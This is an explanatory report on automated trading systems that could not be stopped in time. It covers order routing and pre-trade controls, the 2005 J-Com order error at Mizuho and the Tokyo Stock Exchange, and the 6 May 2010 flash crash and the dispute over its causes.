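# Automated trading systems that could not be stopped in time: flash crashes, runaway orders and the missing power to refuse them

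## How an automated order reaches a market and who can refuse it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures, currencies and other financial instruments by computer programs, which generate the orders, send them to a market and match them. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, dates screen trading by mouse click to the 1990s and automated systems to the 2000s. By 2012 about 91.5% of the volume on US futures exchanges was electronic, according to the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation paper from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). One exchange group cut the round-trip time of a trade from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 milliseconds in 2011.

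*How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a research letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes an older way of trading that had people at every step. Clerks took orders by telephone, wrote them down and passed them on, and anyone who handled an order and knew the current price could notice that it looked wrong. Programs took over most of those steps, and someone had to rebuild the chance to refuse an order in software. Several times since 2005, automated systems have kept trading in large volume after the reason for it had gone. The US firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million this way in 45 minutes in August 2012, by the figure it gave at the time. This section follows a single order to show how that can happen.

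### Prices, orders and the order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each instrument, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against whatever offers are in the book.

Suppose the order book for a share holds offers to sell 300 shares at $10.01, 500 at $10.02 and 1,000 at $10.10. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all of the first two offers and 200 shares of the third, at an average price of just over $10.03. A limit order to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $10.02 buys 800. The other 200 stay in the book as a resting order until somebody sells at that price or the sender cancels the order.

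Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and in this example there is little of it above $10.02. A limit order lets the trader refuse in advance any price worse than the limit. A market order has no such limit, so when liquidity is low, a large one keeps trading at worse and worse prices.

Big investors' orders are usually too large to send to the market all at once, according to staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2014). An execution algorithm therefore splits the whole quantity, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and sends them over time. SEC staff distinguish these algorithms from high-frequency trading, in which firms compete on speed, but the CFTC holds that an automated system can destabilise a market whatever kind of strategy it follows.

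### From the client to the clearing house

When a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares, its manager enters the instruction in an order management system, the software in which a firm records what it intends to trade, for which account and in what quantity. This is almost the only place where the purpose of the trade is recorded. A check at this point can compare the order with the fund's holding and reject it if the manager typed 2,000,000 instead of 200,000. The check cannot account for market conditions an hour later, when the order is executed in smaller pieces.

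The execution algorithm then splits the parent order into, say, 400 child orders of 500 shares, sent at varying, often random, times. It keeps the running total, so it can stop at 200,000 shares if its programmers coded the count correctly. FIA recommends several more checks at this stage. A price tolerance rejects an order too far from the current price. A market data check blocks orders when incoming prices look stale. A limit on repeated executions switches a strategy off after a set number of trades until an authorised person switches it back on. FIA wants the trading firm to set this last limit because the right number depends on the strategy, which the broker and the exchange do not know.

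A router then picks a destination for each child order. In the US stock market, this may be an exchange, an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not a registered exchange) or an off-exchange market maker (a firm that takes the other side of the trade itself), according to an SEC staff report on the events of January 2021. Later checks usually examine each child order without reference to the parent order. Each order for 500 shares looks ordinary, and a maximum order size of 10,000 shares lets every one through, whether the algorithm sends 400 of them or 40,000. To catch the excess, a check has to add up the orders and compare the total with the parent quantity or some other ceiling.

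A clearing broker has a strong reason to refuse bad orders because it is financially responsible for its customers' trades. It can check each order's size and price, and the position the customer has built up through it that day, but it cannot see what the customer is doing through other brokers. Under direct market access, as the CFTC uses the term, orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's systems for review, so the broker depends on limits set on the customer's server or on tools the exchange supplies. In its 2012 rules, the CFTC concluded that a broker in this position could not protect itself without the exchange's help.

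Every check also takes time, and traders compete on speed. Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology vendors. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some clearing brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, so an order that is supposed to pass three layers of control may pass only one.

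At the exchange, orders go through a last set of automatic checks before they reach the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The exchange can limit the size of an order, how far its price can be from the recent price, and the number of messages sent per second. It holds the whole order book for the instrument, so it can judge well whether a price is absurd. But it has no record of why anyone is trading or what they hold elsewhere. Its limits also have to suit every participant, and FIA advises exchanges not to set order size limits too tightly. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price a lot, but not one that slowly added to a position.

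After the match, the trade passes to a clearing house, which settles it and demands collateral from the brokers on both sides. Nobody can refuse the order by then, because it has already become a trade. The clearing house and the brokers can still limit the financial damage, but they need prompt reports to do so. In 2012 some exchanges sent reports of completed trades within microseconds, and others sent them hours later or at the end of the day. FIA argues that credit checks belong after the trade because a customer may use several systems and several brokers, so nobody can work out the full exposure until the reports are combined. The fullest account of what a firm has bought therefore arrives too late for anyone to refuse the orders. Even that account had gaps in 2012, when the Chicago Fed found that at times no firm, broker, exchange or clearing house had a complete picture of a trading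 firm's exposure.

### Refusing, cancelling and undoing

Stopping a trade means something different at each stage. Refusing a new order is the cleanest way, because nothing has been traded yet. Pre-trade controls do this routinely, by refusing any order that fails a check before it reaches the market.

Another trader may fill a resting order before a request to cancel it arrives. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's resting orders automatically if its connection fails. FIA describes this as a best-effort service and thinks it should be optional, because suddenly losing its orders can leave a firm with more risk. A customer who loses the connection to a broker usually has no such service and must ask the broker to cancel the orders by hand.

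A kill switch both cancels the open orders of a firm or system and stops new ones. FIA regards it as a last resort and suggests that good pre-trade controls at every level might make it redundant. They can do so only while they work, and the CFTC counts the failure of built-in risk controls among the ordinary weaknesses of automated systems.

Undoing a completed trade requires a decision by the exchange and changes the position of a counterparty who did nothing wrong. Exchange rulebooks generally allow the exchange to adjust or cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, within a time limit. FIA prefers adjusting the price to cancelling the trade, because the counterparty may already have made further decisions based on it. Since the remedy is for wrong prices, a firm that has bought ten times too much at ordinary prices will probably have to keep what it bought or sell it at whatever price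 the market offers.

### Permission on paper and power in practice

At any point along this path, what someone is formally permitted to do can differ from what they can actually do. Suppose a company gives an employee a payment card and later emails her to stop buying. The card still works until the bank blocks it, so she keeps *execution authority*, the effective power to make a trade happen, whatever the formal permissions are. If the shop's terminal declines any payment above $500 by its own check, without waiting for the bank or the employer, that is *local refusal*. Blocking the card is *revocation*, the withdrawal of a power after someone has granted it, and it does not undo her earlier purchases. In trading, revocation includes cancelling the orders already sent.

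The first two terms come from the analysis of automated systems, and exchanges do not usually use them. FIA speaks of "localized" pre-trade controls, and it does use "revocation" for the withdrawal of a customer's trading access. The idea of execution authority follows Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a Chinese security company. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its argument is conceptual rather than based on trading data. An operator whose title suggests control may be unable to act because someone else can refuse, while an administrator who can change the settings may be able to act alone. Wu and colleagues also point out that a refusal blocks only the route where it is applied, so a broker that rejects a customer's orders has not stopped that customer if a second connection to the exchange remains open.

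The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group concerned with digital identity, argues in its *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that a system should check a permission when someone uses it, because the conditions under which it was granted may no longer hold. A manager may approve a large sale in a calm market at nine but would never have approved it at eleven. Unless something on the order's path to the market checks again, the approval still applies at eleven.

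### What a delay costs

When refusal depends on people, the amount of unwanted trading follows from simple arithmetic:

**unwanted trading = trading rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)**

Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares at $20 a share, and all of them trade. The staff need 40 seconds to notice, 15 to agree on a stop and 5 for the stop to reach the market. In those 60 seconds the program sends 60,000 orders for 6 million shares, with a notional value (quantity times price) of $120 million. If the staff agreed on the stop in half the time, the total would be $15 million lower.

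A check that acts on each order can refuse it without waiting for a person to step in. If the check caps the program at 5,000 orders, it refuses the next one five seconds after the fault begins, when $10 million has been traded and the staff are still unaware. If it compares the running total with the parent order, it can refuse the first order that would take the total over that amount. But a check on order size alone would pass all 60,000 orders, because each is small.

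The invented rate is plausible. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) reports that in 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed the settings of an algorithm, which then sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes, an average of 500 a second. The exchange rejected about 400,000 of them. The same letter cites a warning from Robert Colby, a former deputy director of the SEC's trading division, about customers whose orders bypass the broker's checks. He said that if the broker took two minutes to act on reports of their trades, hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars could take place.

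In the letter's most extreme example, a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee who had nothing to do with its algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to find out. Nearly all of the delay was in detection, so a faster kill switch would not have helped.

The formula simplifies by assuming a steady rate and a steady price. But a program that uses up a market's liquidity gets worse prices as it trades, so its loss can grow faster than the quantity traded.

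### Which episodes count as cases

The episodes in the following sections meet three conditions. The event is documented, machines carried out the trading (although a person may have typed the original instruction), and there was a point after which nobody should have permitted the trading to continue. The last condition takes some judgement, since a client may really want to keep selling while the price falls.

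The 2003 case of the insolvent firm does not meet the first condition, because the Chicago Fed did not name the firm and took the story from a remark the head of the Eurex exchange made at a 2007 conference. Nasdaq's three-hour halt in August 2013 does not meet the third, because a technical fault stopped trading that should have continued.

The documented cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample, so they can show how a stop failed but not how often stops fail. Many high-speed trading firms are private and have no customers, so they can keep their mistakes to themselves. In the 2012 interviews, every exchange, two-thirds of the firms trading their own money and two of the four clearing brokers told the Chicago Fed they had experienced at least one errant algorithm.

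## J-Com, 2005: an exchange that could not process the cancellation

On 8 December 2005 J-Com, a Japanese recruitment company with 14,500 shares, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. A client had asked the broker Mizuho Securities to sell one share at ¥610,000, or about $5,100 (Los Angeles Times, 2005). A Mizuho employee swapped the two numbers when entering the order and offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. Mizuho sent a cancellation 85 seconds later, but the exchange's system did not carry it out, and the mistake cost Mizuho more than ¥40 billion.

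Mizuho sued, and the case depended on when somebody should have stopped the trading, so the courts examined the morning second by second. *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a set of slides by Japan's Software Information Center (SOFTIC) on the appeal judgment, gives the fullest chronology.

### Nine minutes

At 9:27 J-Com had not yet traded. Buyers far outnumbered sellers, and the exchange was showing a special quote, a provisional price that it adjusts in steps until it can match buy and sell orders. The quote had risen from ¥610,000 at 9:00 to ¥672,000, and exchange staff expected no trades for some time.

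The employee entered the order at 9:27:56 and pressed Enter twice to override a warning on the terminal, "Beyond price limit". The lawyer Matsushima (2013) reports in *みずほ証券株式会社 vs株式会社東京証券取引所* that Mizuho told the court the terminal showed the same warning for any sell order at ¥871,000 or less that morning, so the correct order would have triggered it too. The court still counted the override against Mizuho, which had never told the employee what to do when a warning appeared.

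The exchange accepted the order, although it was for 42 times as many shares as existed. Its system had no limit on the price or size of an order (Sogame 2013, *みずほ証券対東証控訴審 情報システム・ソフトウェア障害について*), and the exchange relied on brokers to prevent mistakes. The order put enough shares on offer to satisfy every waiting buyer, so trading began at once.

The exchange and Mizuho both noticed the order within about a minute. Exchange staff, surprised to see J-Com trading, refreshed a screen that listed large orders and suspected an error. At Mizuho, a colleague noticed the huge quantity on offer and mentioned it aloud, and the employee who had typed the order owned up. The colleague sent the cancellation at 9:29:21, when 1,822 shares had traded. Five seconds later the exchange's system sent back a contradictory notice, which reported that the whole 610,000-share order had been executed but gave the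 executed quantity as 1,822 shares.

Under the exchange's manual, staff who suspected an error were to contact the broker and ask for a cancellation. At 9:29:46 one of them called the number Mizuho had registered for this purpose, reached someone other than the person responsible, and gave the wrong stock code. Exchange staff called again with the right code and reached a different employee, who promised to pass the message on. By 9:31:29 more J-Com shares had been traded than existed. In a third call, at 9:32:39, someone at Mizuho said they thought colleagues were dealing with it.

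The staff making these calls could operate a trading halt only after a second group had recommended it and an executive officer had approved it. Four members of that group had been watching J-Com since about 9:30. One suggested that a halt might be unavoidable, and the others wondered whether it was right to stop other participants from trading. They called their manager out of a meeting and briefed the manager for a minute, after which the manager leaned towards a halt. At about 9:34 the manager walked to the surveillance room to see whether staff were preparing a halt, saw people gathered around the terminal, and walked back without speaking to them.

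Mizuho had meanwhile thought of buying the shares in its own sell order. A trader tried this at 9:35:43, but his usual terminal, which had let the original mistake through, refused the purchase because it exceeded an order limit. He bought 500 shares, realised that buying in small pieces would take too long, and moved to an exchange-connected terminal without that limit. Listening to a colleague's telephone call with the exchange, he concluded that no halt was coming and entered the purchase. The sell order disappeared from the book at 9:37:17. About eight seconds later, the exchange's manager took over the call to announce a halt, learned what Mizuho had done, and hung up.

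### Why the system found nothing to cancel

The Tokyo Stock Exchange at first blamed Mizuho, claiming that the broker had put the wrong price in its cancellation. Four days later, in *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005), it withdrew this explanation and admitted a fault in its own system.

The fault involved how the exchange handled prices on a share's first day of trading. J-Com could move ¥100,000 either way from its first traded price, so it had no limits until a trade took place. The mistaken order triggered that trade at ¥672,000, which set the limits at ¥572,000 and ¥772,000. The exchange treated orders outside the limits as if they had been placed at the nearest permitted price, rather than rejecting them, and called this "deemed processing". Most of Mizuho's ¥1 order therefore stayed in the book as an offer at ¥572,000.

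According to SOFTIC, when an order of this kind was only partly filled, one software module recorded this in a database. A second module, which handled cancellations, checked that record to see whether any of the order remained. But the first module erased the record as soon as the first round of matching ended. If a cancellation arrived later, the second module therefore treated the order as fully executed and stopped searching, while the matching continued.

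Fujitsu, which built the system, had introduced this defect while repairing another one. During a test in February 2000, processing stopped when somebody tried to cancel an order that had already been filled. Fujitsu added a condition that ended the search early unless the database showed a partly filled order. The repair worked during the first round of matching, when the database still held that record, and later tests did not reveal the problem.

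Sogame lists seven conditions that had to coincide for the defect to appear, and the system had run for more than five years without a similar failure. Several of the conditions followed from the same mistake, however, so the failure owed less to bad luck than the list suggests. Swapping price and quantity on a listing day produces an enormous order priced far outside any limit, which its sender will want to cancel while buyers are rushing to take it. Repeated attempts also failed for as long as the matching continued, so the cancellation was least likely to work when the order was trading fastest. The Los Angeles Times, quoted by Gruber (2005), reported four attempts, all rejected.

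### Paying for shares that did not exist

Mizuho itself bought 467,688 of the shares. It sold the other 142,311 to outsiders, almost ten times the number of J-Com shares in existence. The exchange would not undo the trades, and told CBS News that it did not cancel transactions even when they came from erroneous orders.

Mizuho could not deliver shares that did not exist, so many of the buyers had to accept money instead. According to SOFTIC's account of the damages, Mizuho received ¥349.1 billion for the shares it sold, paid ¥301.3 billion for purchases and spent another ¥88.6 billion on a "special settlement" with buyers. It lost ¥40.7 billion, or about $340 million at the exchange rate of the time, although the whole of J-Com was worth less than ¥9 billion at the offer price.

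Apart from fees, Mizuho's losses went to the other traders in the market as a group, at an average of about ¥286,000 for each share it had sold to outsiders. Those who bought at ¥572,000 were the best placed, because the price rose to the ¥772,000 limit later that day. Some investors lost money in the swings, and according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005), they were expected to demand compensation from Mizuho.

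### What the courts decided

Mizuho claimed about ¥41.5 billion from the exchange, but its contract with the exchange excluded liability for losses from using the market's facilities except in cases of intent or gross negligence. The Tokyo District Court gave judgment in 2009 and the Tokyo High Court in 2013. The High Court's judgment became final in September 2015, when the Supreme Court refused to hear further appeals, according to JPX's *Notice Regarding Conclusion Of Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

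The High Court held that the exchange had a duty to provide its members with a system that could cancel orders, and had failed to do so. It also held the exchange responsible for any gross negligence by Fujitsu, but would find gross negligence only if the harm had been easy to foresee and avoid. Mizuho's experts argued that anyone who read the source code would have seen that the record was erased. The exchange's experts replied that a reviewer would naturally have checked the record during the first round of matching, when it was still intact. The judges could not decide which side was right, warned against hindsight, and did not hold the exchange liable for the defect.

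The court did not excuse the exchange's failure to halt trading. The exchange had argued that halting was at its discretion, that any duty it owed was to the public and not to individual brokers, and that a mistaken order was part of normal price formation until its sender cancelled it. The court replied that the law gave the exchange the power to halt trading to protect the public and investors, so in some circumstances the exchange had to use it.

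Most of the argument was then about timing. At 9:28 exchange staff could reasonably expect a cancellation to solve the problem. The contradictory notice at 9:29:26 did not change this, because there was no evidence that anyone at the exchange had seen it. By 9:33:25, however, staff could see on their screens that the number of shares traded had passed three times the number in existence and that the order was still in the book. The court allowed a minute or so to carry out a halt, and found that the exchange could have stopped trading by 9:35:00 and was grossly negligent in failing to do so.

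The exchange was therefore liable only for what happened after 9:35. The court put that part of the loss at ¥15.0 billion and deducted 30% for Mizuho's own failings, which left ¥10.5 billion. Those failings included swapping the numbers, overriding the warning, not having a second person check such orders, and not setting a limit based on the number of shares issued. The Tokyo Stock Exchange Group's *訴訟の判決について* (2009) records that the District Court had already reached the same figure and ordered the exchange to pay it, plus a further ¥200 million and interest. Mizuho recovered roughly a quarter of its loss.

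The legal scholar Senzu (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, thought the District Court had been too kind to Mizuho, which he compared to a householder who causes a fire through gross negligence and then complains about the firefighters. He also asked why the duty to halt should begin only when trades reached three times the number of J-Com shares. The judgment gave no clear reason, and trades had passed the actual number almost two minutes earlier. The High Court ruled that the exchange owed Mizuho a working system but no separate duty to cancel the particular order. Most participants in SOFTIC's seminar criticised this ruling as too favourable to the exchange, arguing that a broker on an old trading floor could easily have cancelled the order and that the exchange's obligations should not shrink because it had replaced people with computers.

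The seminar's objection seems stronger. Mizuho sold 89,898 shares to outsiders before 9:35, nearly all of them after it had sent a valid cancellation, and the exchange paid nothing for those sales. The judgment gives an exchange good reason to halt trading faster, but much less reason to make sure cancellations work.

### What each stop would have saved

The court's figures make it possible to compare the points at which the trading could have ended.

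| Possible stop | Time | Shares already sold to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the order on entry | 9:27:56 | 0 |
| A working cancellation | 9:29:21 | 1,822 |
| An automatic halt once trades exceeded the shares in existence | 9:31:29 | 14,696 |
| The halt the High Court thought possible | 9:35:00 | 89,898 |
| Mizuho's purchase of its own order | 9:37:17 | 142,311 |

A working cancellation would have prevented almost 99% of the sales to outsiders. Delay also became more expensive as the morning went on. Between 9:33:25 and 9:35:00, outsiders bought about 29,000 shares a minute, twice the company's total number of shares. Matsushima advises firms that run such systems to rehearse failures in advance, because otherwise they will struggle to decide in time on something as serious as a halt.

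A system could have refused the order just by comparing its size, 610,000 shares, with the 14,500 shares J-Com had outstanding. The number outstanding was easy to find, and the exchange's staff looked it up at about 9:30 while deciding what to do. Either the broker or the exchange could have automated this check, which would have made a cancellation unnecessary. A limit on notional value could have missed the mistake, because 610,000 shares at ¥1 have the same notional value as one share at ¥610,000.

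But a check against the number of shares issued catches only orders for more shares than exist. If the employee had offered 10,000 shares at ¥1, the order would have passed, and Mizuho would have been selling more than two-thirds of the company by mistake. A price check would have caught that order, because ¥1 was far below the quote of ¥672,000. The exchange had a price rule, but used it to correct the order's price and let the quantity through.

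Mizuho argued that the exchange should have had rules to refuse such orders. Both courts left that to the exchange's discretion, and the High Court counted the lack of a limit on Mizuho's own terminal against Mizuho.

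## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: a selling program with no price limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and no news explained either movement. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down more than 300 points when it began to fall steeply at 2:42 p.m. New York time. It lost another 600 points in five minutes and had regained most of them by 3:07. The order that later drew the most attention came from a fund company, which told a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Unlike the mistyped order in the J-Com affair, it contained no mistake, and the program sold the contracts as instructed.

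Staff of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), after almost five months of work.

### The instruction

The contract was the E-Mini S&P 500 future, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Anyone who sells the future gains when the index falls, so an investor who owns shares can sell it as a hedge, to offset losses on the shares. The regulators did not name the seller, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. The seller wanted to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades. The 75,000 contracts had a notional value of about $4.1 billion, or roughly $55,000 each.

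Waddell & Reed used an execution algorithm set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Programs of this type are common. The usual reasoning is that a busy market can absorb more selling, so a large order should disturb the price less if it follows the volume.

The company had sold at least as much in a single day once during the previous twelve months. According to CFTC and SEC staff, on that occasion it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the entire order took about 20 minutes.

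Volume was a poor measure of liquidity that afternoon because it counts completed trades, while liquidity depends on the orders still waiting. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports CFTC staff figures, presented soon after the crash, showing that E-Mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its average level. In the same half-hour, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened and the number of waiting buy orders fell notably. A program that uses volume as a measure of liquidity will sell fastest in those conditions.

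### How resale makes the program sell more

The program's own sales also added to the volume it was following. Suppose investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves. The program begins by selling 9% of that, or 1,800 contracts. If the buyers keep them, total volume rises only to 21,800, and the program sells 1,962 in the next minute. Its sales soon settle at just under 2,000 a minute.

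Now suppose that the buyers are fast traders who do not want to hold the contracts, and that each contract changes hands ten times in the same minute before somebody keeps it. The 1,800 contracts then add 18,000 to the volume, and the program responds to the higher figure.

| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Trades in those contracts | Total market volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
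| 1 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 3,420 | 34,200 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 4,878 | 48,780 | 68,780 |
| 4 | 6,190 | 61,900 | 81,900 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than three times as much as it did in the first, although no investor has any new reason to buy. If each contract it sold changed hands ten times, its sales would eventually level off at 18,000 contracts a minute. With twelve changes of hands they would keep growing, because each contract sold would add twelve trades to the volume, and the program would then sell 9% of that, or 1.08 more contracts.

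### From 2:32 to 2:51

The program started at 2:32. Its buyers included fast traders, who rarely hold a position for long, and arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price gaps between linked markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-Minis while selling SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. Their trades spread the fall in futures prices to the stock market.

Within minutes the fast traders were trying to sell the contracts they had just bought. Together with the program and other sellers, they drove the E-Mini down about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. When few other buyers appeared, they traded largely with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were then left in the book, less than 1% of that morning's level,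 according to CFTC and SEC staff.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then climbed quickly. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, put the E-Mini's full recovery at 2:55.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so, more than half of the order, in the next five and a half minutes, finishing at about 2:51. That was almost three times its earlier average rate. The market was still extremely busy, so its 9% rule made it sell faster. The price rose anyway because buyers had returned.

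### How Stop Logic decides to pause

The exchange calls the function that paused the market Stop Logic, after the stop order. A stop order to sell stays inactive until the market falls to a price its owner has chosen. Investors use these orders to limit their losses. In a thin market, however, one stop order can push the price down far enough to activate the next, and a chain of them can use up the buy orders in the book within milliseconds.

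CME designed Stop Logic to interrupt that chain. Farrell, Krause and Chadid applied for a patent on it in 2003, describing software that compares the price at which a stop order would trade with a permitted range. The trade goes ahead if the price is within the range; otherwise, the exchange stops matching orders. In rule text filed with the CFTC in 2009, CME called this a "reserved state", in which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. Meanwhile, the exchange published the price at which the market would reopen if the pause ended at that moment. Under the patented design, published by Justia, matching resumes once this price is back within a set range or a maximum delay has passed.

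*Flash Crash Conference*, a May 2011 speech by Bryan Durkin, then CME's chief operating officer, describes what triggered the pause in trading. The E-Mini fell 12.75 index points in about half a second. Stop orders for roughly 400 contracts caused the last 6 points of the fall in 5 milliseconds. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for a fraction of a millisecond, and Stop Logic paused the market. Trading reopened three-quarters of a point higher, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

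Stop orders worth a little over $20 million triggered a pause that $1.9 billion of selling by the program had not. Stop Logic did not measure how far the market had fallen since 2:32, or who was selling. If the same decline had come entirely from ordinary orders, Stop Logic would not have paused trading. CME now also uses velocity logic, which pauses a market when the price moves too far within a short period. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* notes that it works regardless of order type.

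The pause stopped all trading for five seconds without removing anyone's permission to trade afterwards. It gave sellers time to cancel their orders and buyers time to return, but the selling program continued under the same instruction.

### When the buyers' systems withdrew

The crash continued after the E-Mini recovered, and the worst prices in individual shares came a few minutes later. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to earlier work cited by Aldrich and colleagues. Other shares traded at up to $100,000.

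Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set thresholds, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. The sudden fall set off these pauses at many firms at about the same time, according to CFTC and SEC staff. Some firms came back with smaller or more cautious orders, and others left the market. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling there.

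These pauses were the kind of safeguard that protects a firm from its own errors, and a firm that cannot tell whether a price is real has good reason not to trade. But the firms that withdrew were the ones that normally stood ready to buy, and their pauses did not stop other people's sell orders from arriving. Neither Waddell & Reed's program nor a private investor's market order had a comparable check. The safeguards therefore removed much of the demand but left the supply in place.

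Many order books were left with only stub quotes, prices at which market makers never expected to trade. Market makers are firms that undertake to offer both a buying and a selling price, and they could meet that duty by offering to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Once the real bids had gone, a market order to sell Accenture shares was executed at one cent.

Attempts by single exchanges to slow trading had limited effect. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but Durkin pointed out that orders then went to other venues with few buyers and no such protection. He was speaking for a competitor in a neighbouring market, but his point is sound, because a refusal by one exchange did not stop an order that could go to another. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell by slightly less than that. Regulators later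 introduced price bands for individual shares and lowered the threshold for market-wide halts.

### The cancelled trades

That evening the stock exchanges and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. They cancelled a trade only if its price was at least 60% away from the price at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not.

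Nobody could have known the 60% figure while trading, so a firm that bought at very low prices could not tell whether its purchases would be cancelled. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them at $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any. Firms that foresaw this had one more reason to stay away when buyers were most needed. Durkin argued for correcting the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, which FIA also prefers. CME itself neither cancelled nor repriced any trades in its index futures that day. It automatically set a limit price for every market and stop order, so an order could not trade at an absurd price when the book was empty.

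### The dispute over the cause

CFTC and SEC staff had the trading records and the cooperation of the firms. By their account, the day was already unusually turbulent amid worries about Greek government debt, and by early afternoon volatility was rising and liquidity was thinning. The program sold into this market, fast traders passed the contracts among themselves and then sold, and the loss of buyers spread from futures to shares. The staff did not claim that the program would have caused a crash on an ordinary day.

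CME Group objected the day after publication. It said the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. It also said the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that more than half of the program's order traded while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed had already said, in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily.

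The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the program followed the previous minute's volume, its share of current trading fell whenever volume rose quickly. In the worked example above, its share is 4.7% in the first minute, although the target is 9%. A share of total sales also combines two different kinds of seller. Fast traders sold huge quantities and bought nearly all of them back, while the program only sold, so other traders had to absorb every contract.

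The rally is better evidence for CME. If the program could sell at almost three times its earlier pace while the price climbed, its selling cannot have been enough to cause a crash by itself. But this also fits the official account, which attributes the crash to a lack of buyers as well as a large seller. CME Group (2015) went further, stating that regulators had agreed with CME that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is an odd summary of the regulators' report, which starts its sequence of events with a sale of futures.

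*The Flash Crash*, a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, several of whom had worked at the CFTC, examined how middlemen behaved before and during the crash. The researchers analysed E-Mini trading second by second and grouped accounts by how they traded, for example as high-frequency traders or market makers. This approach suits the E-Mini because no firm has a formal duty to make a market in it. The researchers explain on the LSE business blog that middlemen can absorb only so much risk, and that on 6 May they did not take on large positions compared with the selling they faced. High-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, which traditional market makers do not do. A 2014 version of the study concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by competing with other participants for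 immediate trades.

This finding explains why the early buying by fast traders did so little to support prices. Buyers took the program's contracts within moments, but hardly any of the risk had moved to anyone willing to keep it.

In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The main allegation was spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to give others a false picture of supply. Sarao had modified commercial trading software to do this. On the day of the crash he had sell orders worth about $200 million in the E-Mini book, placed some way above the current price, and his software replaced or changed them 19,000 times. The CFTC considered him at least significantly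 responsible for the imbalance between sell and buy orders. An academic expert supported its case with an analysis suggesting that such imbalances affect later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, but the plea did not settle whether he had helped to cause the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea with more detailed data than earlier researchers had used. They bought the E-Mini's order book from CME, with ten price levels on each side and every change recorded to the millisecond, and added Nasdaq's order data for SPY and the record of SPY trades on all public exchanges. They found that sell orders did pile up during the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market, as Sarao's methods would produce. On a range of sample days, they found little or no relationship between imbalances at that distance and later price movements.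 They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash and that he could not have foreseen it, but the official explanation was consistent with their data.

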